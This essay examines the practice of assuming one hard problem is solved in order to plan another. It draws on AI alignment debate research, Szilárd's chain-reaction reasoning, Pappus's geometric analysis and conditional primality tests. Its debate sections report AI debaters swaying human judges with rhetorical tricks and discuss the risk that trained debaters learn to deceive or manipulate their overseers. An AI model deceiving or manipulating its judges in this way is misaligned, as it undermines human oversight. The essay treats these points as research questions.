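# Assuming One Hard Problem Is Solved in Order to Plan Another

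## Assuming one problem solved in order to plan another

Researchers who face several unsolved problems often assume that one is solved and ask what they could then do about another. They do this in economics, mathematics, computer science and planning for the long-term future, and very often in AI safety research. The practice has a poor reputation, largely because of a joke. A physicist, a chemist and an economist are on a desert island with a can of food and no way to open it. The physicist suggests smashing the can with a rock, and the chemist suggests corroding the lid with seawater. The economist says, "Assume we have a can opener." Barry Popik, in *Assume you have a can opener*, traces the joke to at least 1970, when Kenneth Boulding printed it in *Economics as a Science*, and thinks it may have begun among British economists.

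The joke is a little unfair. The American Institute for Economic Research concedes this when it retells the story, since any abstraction leaves something out. Whether the assumption is reasonable also depends on the island. If a ship delivered kitchenware every week, the economist could sensibly assume a can opener, and the three of them could plan how to share the beans.

A researcher can suppose that X is solved and ask whether Y could then be done. The claim that X is solved is the assumed solution, and Y is the target problem. If the answer is yes, the result is a conditional: if X, then Y. The conditional can be true and well argued while X remains unsolved, but it doesn't deliver Y until someone discharges the assumption by replacing it with a proof, a working method or evidence. A negative answer can be more useful, because it shows that X is not the only obstacle and that years of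 work on X alone would not deliver Y.

### AI alignment and its open problems

AI alignment is the task of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers or users intend. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe it as making sure that AI systems reliably do what humans want. Systems can fail at this in mundane ways. A news feed trained on clicks and likes, for example, gets good at collecting them, but may not show readers what they would choose if they thought about it. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, compare this to firms' old mistake of rewarding one thing while hoping for another, and warn that more capable systems may find such loopholes faster and leave people less time to step in.

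Much of the difficulty lies in the phrase "what humans want". Human values here are whatever it is about people that makes some outcomes better than others by their own standards. Nobody has managed to write them down. Irving and Askell assume that they are too complex for simple rules, partly because values are hard to separate from facts. To apply a rule that mentions gender, a system must be able to recognise gender, and they cite tests in which commercial classifiers had a 1% error rate on white men but failed to recognise black women up to 34% of the time. People can also judge a case correctly without being able to state the rule they used, and they contradict themselves. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagined a person who does not want to live past a hundred but who, each year, will want to live to the next.

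As of early 2019, specialists in AI safety had not agreed on what kind of thing a value is. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Literature Review*, reviewed proposals by 22 writers and found theories that contradict each other. The theories disagree about whether values are hidden inside the brain or exist only in what people choose or approve. They also range in complexity from two drives, survival and reproduction, to a vast table of associations between concepts and rewards.

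If people cannot state their values, perhaps a machine can learn them. One way is for researchers to ask people many questions about which action or outcome is better, train a model on the answers, and then train the AI system to score well according to that model. Another is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes what a person does and infers the goal behind it. People don't pursue their goals well, which makes this harder. *Alignment Newsletter 38* points out that the method has to allow for people's systematic biases, which is difficult, and that an impossibility result is an obstacle.

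Armstrong's result treats a person's behaviour as the output of a planning procedure *p* applied to a set of goals *R*. A different procedure *p′* with different goals *R′* can produce exactly the same behaviour, so that *p*(*R*) = *p′*(*R′*), and no amount of observation can distinguish the two pairs. For example, someone who loses every game of chess may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be very good at it. To choose between these readings, the observer must assume something about how rational people are, which they cannot infer from the games.

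Debate is a proposal for getting better answers from human judges. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a person reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. In Irving and Askell's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the first has no answer. The judge needed no prior knowledge of passport services. The hope is that the best way to win is to give true and useful answers, but Irving and Askell acknowledge that a judge with strong biases could instead reward debaters who learn to exploit them. They suspect that debate improves the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and worsens the verdicts of those below it.

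Debate relies on what the systems say, whereas interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network represents and computes from its internals. One reason to do this is that training can produce a system whose goal matches the intended one during training but departs from it afterwards. Kenton and colleagues point out that researchers could ask the system about its goals but would not know whether to trust the answer.

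The first reason to assume one alignment problem is solved while planning another is that these problems are all open at the same time. Irving and Askell divide alignment into three parts (defining human values, gathering data about them, and finding algorithms that learn reliably from the data) and say they are significantly uncertain about all three. A researcher who waited for a definition of human values before gathering data might wait an entire career.

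The second reason is that the systems people worry about most do not exist yet. In 2019 no AI system could hold a real debate in ordinary language, and in 2021 Kenton and colleagues wrote that researchers had tried debate and related methods only in toy domains. Today's models argue fluently, so that limitation no longer applies. But debate is meant to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and applying results from present models to that case requires an assumption about future ones.

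### Dividing work, probing a problem, planning action

People make such suppositions for different purposes, and the purpose decides how much it matters whether anyone ever solves X.

The most ordinary reason to assume a problem is solved is to divide the work. Irving and Askell wanted to know whether people could judge debates between AIs well enough, but there were no AI debaters yet. They proposed setting the machine-learning problem aside and having people play the debaters. This makes the question a social-science experiment, which a psychologist can run without any training in AI. OpenAI was hiring social scientists for this work when Irving and Askell announced their paper on its website.

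Seven years later, researchers no longer need stand-ins and can test the question about judges with real AI debaters. The results so far are only mildly encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, argue over little-known developments in science and technology before judges without expertise in them. Each judge chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one answer, a set-up known as consultancy, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). This comparison favours debate, though 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

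In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested for the weakness that Irving and Askell had feared. Their 369 participants read AI-written debates about detective stories and named the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: needless length, jargon, fallacies, or an early claim meant to anchor the reader. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The direction of the effect is worrying, but the figure should be treated with some care. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge in a preliminary screening, and none of the four tricks had a statistically significant effect on its own.

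The debaters did not train against their judges in either experiment. This matters because Irving and Askell had asked whether the *winning* strategy is honest, and had warned that practised debaters might learn to lie successfully where beginners fail. The division of work has therefore partly succeeded. Debaters now exist and judges have faced them, but these experiments still rely on an untested assumption about how debaters behave after long training to win.

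Supposing that X is solved can also help probe what a problem consists of, even if nobody ever solves X. At an informal conference on AI safety, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger proposed assuming that the problem of defining human values was solved. He later explained in a comment under Stuart Armstrong's *Assuming we've solved X, could we do Y...* (2018) that he was concerned with debate and similar schemes, in which AI helpers inform a human decision. If "what we want" is defined as whatever a person would decide after deliberating for as long as they liked, the scheme has a clear task: to reproduce in seconds a decision that would take the person billions of years.

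Having assumed a definition, Krueger could identify the remaining problem, which is that nobody can check such an answer. Researchers can train the system on questions that people settle quickly, where they can compare its answers with the right ones, but they can only hope that the training carries over to other questions. Krueger also imagined two copies of himself, one with AI helpers and one without, reaching different decisions on the same question. He leaned towards trusting the copy without helpers, because he feared that the helpers had influenced the other in some undesirable way. His reasoning shows, without defining human values, that even a good definition would leave a serious problem of testing.

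Planning action is the most demanding use of such an assumption, because people commit money and years based on it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a view, common among those who expect AI far more capable than humans, that either we fail to align it and humanity loses power permanently, or we succeed and then use aligned AI to solve all our other problems. On this view, we should work on alignment and leave the rest for later. The paper objects mainly that some of the other challenges will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and that some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only beforehand. *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, a forum post, reaches a different plan from a similar starting point. It argues that several hard problems would remain after alignment, that research is very unlikely to solve them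 all in time, and that effort should therefore go into raising the chance that they get solved at all.

### Armstrong's warning

Krueger's remark at the conference prompted Armstrong to write a short post on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much early discussion of alignment. GreaterWrong (2018), a mirror of the forum, dates the post to 11 December 2018. The post is the most direct statement of what can go wrong with this kind of reasoning. Armstrong objects that when X is poorly defined, assuming it is solved may mean assuming almost nothing, or assuming so much that the target problem, Y, is solved too. Speaker and listener can then discuss Y at length without noticing which they have assumed.

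A plan that assumes a problem is solved depends on exactly what the assumption grants. The can opener joke, for example, has two versions. In one, the economist assumes a can opener, so someone still has to open the can. In the other, which *New Scientist* printed in 1977, he assumes that the can is already open. "Suppose alignment is solved" is ambiguous in a similar way. One problem that Kenton and colleagues discuss as alignment is how to build an agent that is *trying* to do what a human wants, though such an agent might still be bad at it. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* requires much more, including, among other things, that people have built superintelligent AI, gained access to its main benefits, and avoided losing control of it. A plan that is safe if alignment is solved in Carlsmith's sense could be reckless if it is solved only in the first sense. It helps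 when researchers state the limits themselves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) says explicitly that its experiments don't test the full safety case for debate, only whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal in fields where the right answer can be verified.

Another question is whether X and Y are separable, meaning that a solution to one stays correct whatever solution the other gets. Dividing the work depends on separability more than on anything else, and in alignment it is in doubt. Kenton and colleagues report that one of them, the philosopher Iason Gabriel, questions whether engineers can work on *how* to align a system while others decide what to align it *to*. Different targets require different data, some of it costly or unreliable, and a technique that suits one target may not be feasible for another.

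Another question is who will solve the assumed problem, and by when. OpenAI was at least advertising for people to study the judges. What Krueger learned from his assumption would hold even if the problem were never solved. But a plan that leaves every other problem to a future aligned AI fails if that AI comes late.

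## What "solved" can mean

Armstrong opens *Assuming we've solved X, could we do Y* with an imagined scene set in 1933, just after the physicist Leó Szilárd has thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Worried researchers at forerunners of today's AI safety institutes ask whether they could build a bomb, assuming they have solved chain reactions in practice. If "solved" means that they have detailed plans for a working bomb, with the calculations done and every step within reach of a rich industrial state, the answer is trivially yes. But it could also mean only that some collection of matter supports a chain reaction. Armstrong calls this assumption almost completely useless, because the researchers would still have to work out every detail of chain reactions before they could tell whether a bomb was possible.

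A planner can assume a lot under a strong reading of "solved", such as finished bomb plans, but only a little under a weak reading, such as the existence of suitable matter. Armstrong is right about the bomb plans, but I doubt any historian of physics would accept what he says about the weak reading, because Szilárd worked from one.

### What Szilárd assumed

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 while crossing a street near Russell Square in London. The day before, Ernest Rutherford, a leading authority on radioactivity, had dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as moonshine. Szilárd didn't know how to do it, and nobody would discover fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus, for another five years. His idea was a conditional claim that if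 some element absorbs one neutron and emits more than one, a large enough mass of it can sustain a chain reaction.

Suppose each neutron leads, on average, to *k* new neutrons that go on to strike further nuclei. After *n* rounds, one neutron has become *k*ⁿ. If *k* is 2, eighty rounds produce about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. If *k* is 0.9, a thousand neutrons dwindle to less than one over the same eighty rounds. The reaction grows only if *k* exceeds 1. The mass has to be large because neutrons escape through the surface, and a small lump loses a greater share of them.

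Szilárd's supposition was weak in the way Armstrong describes. He supposed that suitable matter exists, without knowing which matter or why it would behave that way. But his supposition was precise enough that he could test any element by putting neutrons in and counting how many came out. He applied for a patent on the scheme in 1934 and went looking for the element. His early candidates, beryllium and indium, were wrong, but that didn't disprove his claim that a chain reaction would be possible if a suitable element existed. Anderson, in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*, credits Szilárd with having "invented" the chain reaction eight years before Enrico Fermi built one in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

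When news of fission reached him in early 1939, Szilárd already knew what to ask about uranium. The physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he thought of chain reactions, and Fermi answered "Nuts!", explaining that he meant a remote possibility, which he put at 10 percent. Writing in Physics Today (1978), Victor Weisskopf recalled that many physicists hoped the number of neutrons per fission would turn out too low for a bomb, but it was high enough. People could estimate the chances and then measure the number because Szilárd's condition was exact, whereas it would have been hard to give odds on a condition as vague as "the issue of chain reactions is solved".

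People can make a precise supposition and still not look in the right place. In the same article, *A peril and a hope*, Weisskopf argued that theorists could have predicted fission before anyone saw it. The electrical repulsion inside a nucleus grows with the square of the number of protons, while the nuclear attraction grows only in proportion to that number, so a heavy enough nucleus must become unstable. Physicists knew enough about the nuclear force by 1938 to work this out. Szilárd had known for years what property he wanted, and the heaviest elements were the place to look for it.

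Armstrong also has a point about the bomb. Szilárd's conditional ends in a chain reaction, which is not yet an explosion. After the discovery of fission, Otto Frisch wrote a review for the British Chemical Society in which he mentioned a chain reaction only to discount it. Most natural uranium is the isotope uranium-238, which slows fast neutrons down and captures them, and Frisch thought that slow neutrons could never produce more than a modest explosion. Then, in 1940, he and Rudolf Peierls supposed that they had pure uranium-235, the rare isotope, and calculated how much a bomb would need, although they had no practical way of separating the isotopes. They got a pound or two. The true figure is much larger, but their answer was in kilograms rather than tons, and the British government took the bomb seriously because of it.

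So researchers got from the idea to the bomb through several narrow suppositions. Henry Smyth's official account of the project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, explains the physics the same way, and at one point Smyth admits that he seems to be "piling one supposition on another". He has already assumed that mass and energy are equivalent, and now he assumes that nuclei can rearrange themselves into lighter products and release the difference in mass as energy. A reader can check each assumption separately and see what fails if it is false.

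This approach is called exploratory engineering when people apply it to machines that nobody has built. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* describes it as working out a detailed and plausible engineering route to some future technology, such as brain emulation. Its example is a study of self-replicating space probes by Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong evidently accepts assuming things that do not exist, but he objects to doing so loosely.

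### The argument about human values

When Armstrong and Krueger talked at the conference, they had in mind a rough definition of human values as the answers people would give to specific questions if they could reflect on them for thousands of years. The definition doesn't specify the circumstances of that reflection, which matter a great deal because somebody might coerce or trick people into giving answers that suit an AI.

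If we assume we have the definition, we can ask whether an AI could safely carry it out through debate. The AI might coerce or trick the judge during the debate. Armstrong argues that if the definition does not settle what counts as trickery, the assumption may not have helped at all, because the same issues come back. If it does, the assumption has already solved much of the implementation problem. In the extreme case, the definition is computer code that resolves every contradiction in what people want, along with questions such as what an agent is and how to count people who do not exist yet. The question of whether an AI could safely implement human values then becomes "can the AI run code?"

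Krueger answered in the comments that he had wanted to set human values aside because they seemed mostly irrelevant to his question of whether AI helpers can quickly reproduce the decisions of a trusted process. He conceded that taking such a process for granted ignores Armstrong's worries. After the discussion, he also found it useful to separate an ideal process that defines what we want from a means of approximating it. Armstrong agreed, but added that nobody can fully separate the two yet. Krueger did not see why they couldn't be separated, and thought it reasonable, within a discussion, to assume that some tolerable way of specifying "manipulation" exists in principle.

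I think Krueger is right about his own question and Armstrong is right about the more general one. On a short question, a tester can compare what people decide with and without helpers. If the helpers have manipulated somebody into a different decision, the difference shows, even if the tester has no definition of manipulation. On long questions, no such comparison is possible. To know whether a debate was safe, somebody has to examine the debate itself and decide whether it contained manipulation, and knowing that a specification exists in principle doesn't help them do that.

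Another commenter asked why Krueger needed the assumption at all. In debate, two AIs try to convince an audience, which does not seem to require a definition of human values. The commenter thought the important question was what we can infer about an AI that beats every other AI. This is a fair description of how debate works, but it leaves out the standard of success. Nobody can judge whether the winner's advice is good or bad without at least a rough account of what people want.

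Armstrong offers two ways to assume more carefully. The first is to state exactly what is available, for example an algorithm that would take a decade to compute what humans would decide after a thousand years of debate. We would still need to work out how to approximate the output in reasonable time and whether it is a good definition of human values. The second is to assume only some property of human values that seems certain or likely. For example, most human values count against the extinction of all intelligent beings in the cosmos, so we can ask whether debate would lead to it. On a smaller scale, we can assume that our values are compatible with an AI telling us informative truths, and check whether a debating AI does so.

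### One decision under four readings

Dale and Saad note in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that "human values" is a flexible expression whose meaning writers often leave intuitive. "Human values are solved" is no less flexible. It helps to take one decision and see how it changes as the assumption gets stronger.

A river floods a town every few years. The council can build a dam, which would drown a village upstream, or it can move the town to higher ground. Two AI systems debate the choice before the mayor, who will follow the advice of whichever convinces her.

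One could assume only that one of the two plans really is better by the values of the people involved. Some theorists think that people's values do not exist until somebody asks about them. The assumption rules that out for the dam, where it would mean that neither debater could be right beforehand. But it does not make the debaters' advice safe, because the mayor still does not know which plan is better and has no new way to tell whether the debaters know. She still needs debate to forecast the floods, find out what the villagers would lose, and weigh the one against the other.

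This is Armstrong's useless reading, and unlike Szilárd's, it comes with no test. Armstrong's suggestion about properties can supply one. Nobody in the valley wants a dam that bursts on the town, so researchers could plant a fatal flaw in one of the plans, run many debates about it, and count how often the judge picks the flawed plan anyway, as Szilárd could count neutrons. This tests for only one gross error, and a judge who always avoids the bursting dam could still be wrong about the village.

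Now suppose someone has found a correct definition, but it takes too long to compute. Armstrong's algorithm, for example, needs a decade per question. The council could run it and wait, through two or three more floods. Or it could use debate as an approximation, by asking the debaters to predict in an afternoon what the algorithm would answer after ten years. The assumption settles what trickery means inside the imagined thousand years of reflection, because the algorithm already contains whatever conditions its designers chose, but it doesn't stop a debater from tricking the mayor during the afternoon's debate.

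How far researchers could trust the afternoon's answer depends on how slow the definition is. A thousand machines running the algorithm continuously would finish about a hundred questions a year, and researchers could compare those answers with what debate had advised. If debate gives the wrong advice one time in a hundred, a hundred checks have a 63% chance of catching at least one mistake. Even if all hundred came out clean, the true error rate could still be 3%, but the checks would provide some evidence that debate is reliable. In Krueger's version, the trusted process might need billions of years, so researchers would have to rely on debate unchecked for the questions that matter most.

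Sampling has a further weakness, raised in the comments. If we treat the trusted process as a black box, debate may be unable to approximate it on some class of questions, and a clean test shows only that the test included no such question. One commenter imagined a person whose brain contains a scrambling function, which they can use but not inspect, and a hidden state that changes with every use. The person can find out what comes out after a million uses by running the function a million times, but no AI helper can learn a shortcut, because the scrambling leaves no pattern to learn from. The commenter meant this as an analogy for philosophical reflection, in which each conclusion changes the mind that will draw the next one.

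Krueger replied that the human stays in charge and can ignore the advisers. This is true, but a mayor who ignores her advisers gives the answer she can reach in an afternoon, not the one she would reach after a thousand years, which the definition requires. The more serious doubt is about the analogy, because nobody has shown that reflection resembles a scrambling function, and people who think about the same question for a long time sometimes converge. Still, the example proves that a definition could be entirely correct even if debate could not find the answer it specifies.

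The work that remains after assuming a definition of human values depends on the definition, so assuming one without saying which leaves that work unspecified. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala argues that no satisfactory definition exists and proposes defining human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, which is roughly its running estimate of how good things are. If Sotala is right, the difficult step is extracting those representations from the villagers' brains, and it is not obvious that a debate would help with that.

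In the next case, the council has an oracle, an imagined device that correctly answers one stated type of question, with nothing said about how. (Oracles come from complexity theory, where they have exact rules.) This one takes full descriptions of any two outcomes and reports which is better by human values. In one respect this helps a great deal, because an oracle that can compare any two outcomes has already settled the hard philosophical problems those comparisons raise. *Alignment Newsletter 38* notes that a goal an AI could pursue over the long term would have to settle such problems, including the nature of identity and population ethics, the question of how to compare futures that contain different people.

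The council still has to find a plan, though. Suppose that the scheme for the valley involves 67 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to raise the dam by a metre and whether to move the school first. That makes 2⁶⁷ possible plans, which is more than 10²⁰. Finding the best of 10²⁰ plans by comparing them in pairs takes at least 10²⁰ − 1 comparisons, because every other plan has to lose at least once before the council can rule it out, and each comparison has only one loser. At a billion comparisons a second, this takes 10¹¹ seconds, or over 3,000 years. A million oracles working in parallel would finish in 28 hours, but another twenty yes-or-no choices would raise the time to over 3,000 years again.

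The council may not need the best plan. If it draws plans at random and keeps the best one it finds, 459 draws give it a 99% chance of landing in the top hundredth of all plans. About 4.6 billion draws give it the same chance of landing in the top billionth, and the oracle could evaluate that many in five seconds. So the search is hopeless only if the council insists on the optimum. But most random plans for a valley are absurd, so even the top hundredth may still be bad. Debaters could help by proposing sensible plans, and the oracle would protect the mayor from most of the harm a dishonest proposal could do, since she could use it to compare the proposal with leaving the valley alone.

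But she could do so only if she knew what the proposal would lead to. The oracle compares outcomes, but the council has only plans, so somebody has to predict whether the dam will hold and where the villagers will go. If a debater describes the outcome falsely, the oracle will correctly judge an outcome that won't happen. Debate would still be needed to settle the facts, and it would be no safer for that purpose than before. One commenter doubted debate because a debater can always protect its case by adjusting or adding background assumptions. Here, the debater could blame the instruments when the flood records contradict the forecast.

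Finally, suppose that a fast program can score any outcome by human values, and that an AI can call it as often as it likes. The mayor no longer has to judge values, so a debater can't exploit the biases she might have in weighing the village against the town. If the program also handles what Armstrong calls ontology issues, by translating the AI's own picture of the world into the terms in which human values apply, then the AI can feed its predictions straight into the program without describing them to anybody, and debate about what people want is no longer needed.

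Even so, I think Armstrong is a little quick to reduce the whole matter to running code. A spreadsheet can run code, but the council needs a system whose actions depend on the program's output and which makes honest predictions before it calls the program. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, distinguishes three philosophical problems about machines that learn values: how a system could learn its final values at all, when judging one against another seems to require a further standard; how to infer a system's values from its physical or computational structure; and the ethical question of which values to choose. The fast program might answer the ethical question, but the council still couldn't tell from it whether the AI has adopted the program's scores as its goal or merely calculates them. Debate might still be useful for this, and for forecasts that the council wants challenged.

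Even the ethical question stays partly open. Dale and Saad point out that it is far from obvious that we should align AI with human preferences, since some humans are sadists. An AI perfectly aligned with human values would also share their flaws.

Such a program may also be impossible. *Alignment is infinite* argues that it is confused to think of alignment as a finite problem that somebody could solve, or to imagine a textbook from the future that contains the solution. On this view, alignment is like mathematics, where people develop widely useful methods but never finish. If the same is true of human values, nobody could ever produce the fast program, and a plan that assumes it is very little help in deciding what to do. I am not sure it is true of human values, but the possibility is a reason to prefer the modest readings when they are precise enough to work with.

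### Does someone thinking alone need to be this careful?

Rohin Shah, who started the *Alignment Newsletter* according to its EA Forum page, thought that Armstrong's argument applies well to communication but much less to one person thinking about a problem. A listener will probably interpret a loose assumption differently from the speaker, so the speaker should be precise. Someone thinking alone usually has a fairly detailed intuitive model of what they mean. Shah could tell you whether his assumption included the solution to some further problem, even if he had never written the assumption down. Making it precise would take a lot of work and would probably not improve his thinking much, so he waits until he has an insight worth making rigorous. He thought most research proceeds this way.

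Armstrong answered that it depends on the person. Before he noticed the problem, he occasionally assumed "human values solved" in his own head, which misled him.

*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to a critic of arguments about AI risk, draws a distinction between vague and equivocal terms that helps here. An argument equivocates when it moves from A to B and from B to C by steps that each seem obvious, but B means something different in each step. A term can be vague without this happening. One sign that a term is only vague is that the substance of the argument survives when we paraphrase the term away, and the reply claims this is true of "general intelligence" in the better arguments about AI.

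Shah is in effect claiming that his private assumptions are vague but not equivocal. That is often plausible, but it is easy to equivocate with the phrase "human values are solved". For example, someone might argue that philosophers and psychologists may well settle what human values are, that an AI can simply act on those values once they are settled, and that we may therefore well get an AI that acts on human values. The first step is believable if "settled" means that somebody has found a definition, but the second is believable only if it means a fast program. If the word has the same meaning in both steps, one of them stops being obvious. Someone who makes this mistake in private thought has no listener to ask which meaning they intend.

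Krueger's experience is some evidence for each side. As Shah would expect, he came to the conference with a good question that was clear in his own mind. But he reported afterwards that the discussion had made him more aware of an implicit assumption that some idealised decision process counts as "what we want". Although he had a detailed model, he had not given this part of it much attention until other people pressed him on it.

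Shah's test is whether you could say what your assumption includes if somebody asked. I think it's a good test, provided that you do ask yourself, which takes a few minutes. Does my assumption cover what counts as manipulation? Does it let me compute an answer, or only know that there is one? Someone exploring an idea can leave these questions for later, as Shah does, but someone about to choose a year's work based on the conclusion should answer them first.

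## Conditional results in mathematics and computing

Greek geometers often attacked a problem by supposing that they had already solved it. Pappus of Alexandria described this method in the fourth century AD. *Pappus on analysis and synthesis in geometry*, a page on the history of mathematics site MacTutor, gives the passage in English. In analysis, the first stage, the geometer treats the thing sought "as if it were already done", asks what it could have resulted from, and works back until he reaches something he already knows. Synthesis then reverses these steps, and only this second stage proves the result.

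Given a circle with centre O and a point P outside it, the task is to draw a line from P that just touches the circle. In the analysis, the geometer assumes that the line has already been drawn and touches the circle at T. A tangent is perpendicular to the radius it meets, so OTP is a right angle. T therefore lies on the circle with diameter OP, which the geometer knows how to draw. In the synthesis, he draws this new circle, marks a point T where it crosses the original one, and joins P to T. Since T is on the new circle, OTP is a right angle, so PT is a tangent.

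If P is inside the original circle, the new circle lies wholly inside it, so the two never cross. In Pappus's terms, the geometer has come upon something impossible, so the original problem is impossible too.

The construction works because every step holds in both directions. Suppose the geometer had noticed instead that PT, as a shorter side of a right-angled triangle, must be shorter than PO. This is true of the tangent and easy to arrange, but it is also true of countless lines from P that cut through the circle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Conceptions of Analysis* points out, one statement can follow from another without the second following from the first. Some scholars defend Pappus by translating his word for "consequences" more loosely, as things that go together. Others say that he meant reversible steps, and that the purpose of synthesis is to check that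 they do reverse.

Aristotle compared this method to practical deliberation, in which people work back from what they want to something they know how to do. People can make the same mistake when they deliberate. For example, if debate reliably led judges to the truth, judges would become more accurate after reading a debate. The judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment did become more accurate, but they could have improved because the dishonest debater happened to argue badly, so the improvement doesn't establish that debate is reliable. A failure to improve would have been easier to interpret, because a supposition with a false consequence must be false, whether or not the steps can be reversed.

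### A fast test for primes

Pappus assumes the result he is seeking, but mathematicians also assume solutions to other problems, as alignment researchers do. They have done this most often with the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which some call the extended Riemann hypothesis. It concerns L-functions, which carry information about how the primes are distributed. Each L-function equals zero at certain points in a strip of the complex plane, and the hypothesis is that all of those points lie on the strip's middle line. Mathematicians widely believe it but have not proved it.

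*Riemann's Hypothesis and Tests for Primality* (Miller, 1976) uses the extended Riemann hypothesis to test quickly whether a number *n* is prime. It starts from Fermat's theorem that if *n* is prime and *a* is not a multiple of *n*, then *a*ⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by *n*. If the remainder is different for any such *a*, *n* is composite. But some composite numbers, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17), pass this test for every *a* that shares no factor with them.

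Miller detected these numbers by also checking smaller powers. For example, 2⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561, as it would if 561 were prime. But 2¹⁴⁰ leaves remainder 67, and 67 − 1 = 66 shares the factor 33 with 561, so 561 is not prime.

The hypothesis rules out the remaining danger, that the smallest *a* to expose some composite number would be enormous. PrimePages' *Finding primes & proving primality* states that if the hypothesis is true and *n* passes for every *a* below 2(log *n*)², then *n* is prime. For a number of a hundred digits, that means at most about 106,000 trials, whereas dividing by every number up to the square root would take about 10⁵⁰ divisions.

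Miller printed "(ERH)" beside this theorem. He also proved a slower test correct without the hypothesis, so a reader can see how much speed the assumption adds. If the hypothesis were false, only the faster test's "prime" verdicts would be in doubt. The test would run just as fast and still pass every prime, and any number it called composite would still be composite, because it would have found the evidence.

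Rabin (1980), in *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality*, removed the assumption by accepting a small chance of error. He proved that at least three quarters of the numbers below any composite *n* reveal that it is composite, so a tester can choose values of *a* at random instead of relying on a small one. After *k* choices, the chance of missing a composite is below 1/4ᵏ, which for 50 choices is less than one in 2¹⁰⁰. Rabin took this to mean that the procedure makes, on average, no more than one mistake in 2¹⁰⁰ uses. He did not treat it as the probability that a particular number is prime, since a number either is or isn't prime. He thought that even the one in 10¹⁸ he got from 30 choices was small compared with the rate at which computers make errors.

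To find a large prime of some special form, Rabin tested one candidate after another, and in some cases he still needed an unproved assumption, such as the Riemann hypothesis, to guarantee that there were enough primes to find. If that assumption failed, the search would run on without finding anything, and the user would notice. Relying on the assumption here is much safer than relying on it in a primality test, where its failure could lead people to trust a wrong answer.

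Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena (2004), in *PRIMES is in P*, finally gave a primality test that is fast, never wrong and free of unproved assumptions, which they had announced in 2002. The test relies on the fact that, when *n* is prime, every middle coefficient in the expansion of (*X* + 1)ⁿ is a multiple of *n*. For *n* = 3, the middle coefficients are 3 and 3. For *n* = 4, they are 4, 6 and 4, and since 6 is not a multiple of 4, 4 must be composite. Computing every coefficient would take too long for a large *n*, so the test compares shortened versions of such expansions, and most of the paper proves that a modest number of comparisons is enough.

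Agrawal and colleagues also used conjectures, but only to argue that their test could be made faster. They proved that its running time grows roughly as the 7.5th power of the number of digits, and showed that a conjecture about the density of certain primes would reduce this to the sixth power. Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance then proved the sixth power for a modified version. Another conjecture would have allowed a variant that needs only the third power. Checks on numbers up to 10¹⁰ had found no counterexample, but Lenstra and Pomerance gave a heuristic argument that the conjecture is false. The correctness of the original test does not depend on it.

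Researchers found an unconditional test without proving the Riemann hypothesis, though in 1976 it would have been reasonable to think they needed to prove it first. A planner who has shown that X is enough for Y should therefore be slow to conclude that Y requires X.

### Arguing from both branches

Mathematicians have also removed the need for an assumption by proving that the same conclusion follows if it is false. The best-known case concerns factorisation. Among ordinary whole numbers, 6 factors into primes in only one way, as 2 × 3. If we add √−5 to the system, 6 also equals (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of the four factors can be factored further. The class number of such a system measures how far unique factorisation fails, and it is 1 when factorisation is unique.

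Each system has a negative whole number *d*, its discriminant. The class number is 1 when *d* = −163. This is connected with Euler's observation in 1772 that *x*² − *x* + 41 is prime for every whole number *x* from 1 to 40 (Goldfeld, 1985, *Gauss' Class Number Problem for Imaginary Quadratic Fields*). Gauss conjectured in 1801 that class numbers grow without limit as *d* becomes more negative, which would mean that each class number belongs to only finitely many systems.

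Stark (2007), in *The Gauss Class-Number Problems*, explains why the generalised Riemann hypothesis implies this. By a formula of Dirichlet's, for *d* below −4 the class number is

*h* = √|*d*| · *L*(1) / π,

where *L*(1) is the value at 1 of an L-function that belongs to *d*. Since √|*d*| keeps growing, *h* can stay small only if *L*(1) shrinks almost as fast. If the hypothesis is true, the function has no zeros close to 1, and *L*(1) cannot fall below a constant divided by log |*d*|. So *h* must grow. Stark credits Edmund Landau with this step in 1918, while MacTutor credits Erich Hecke.

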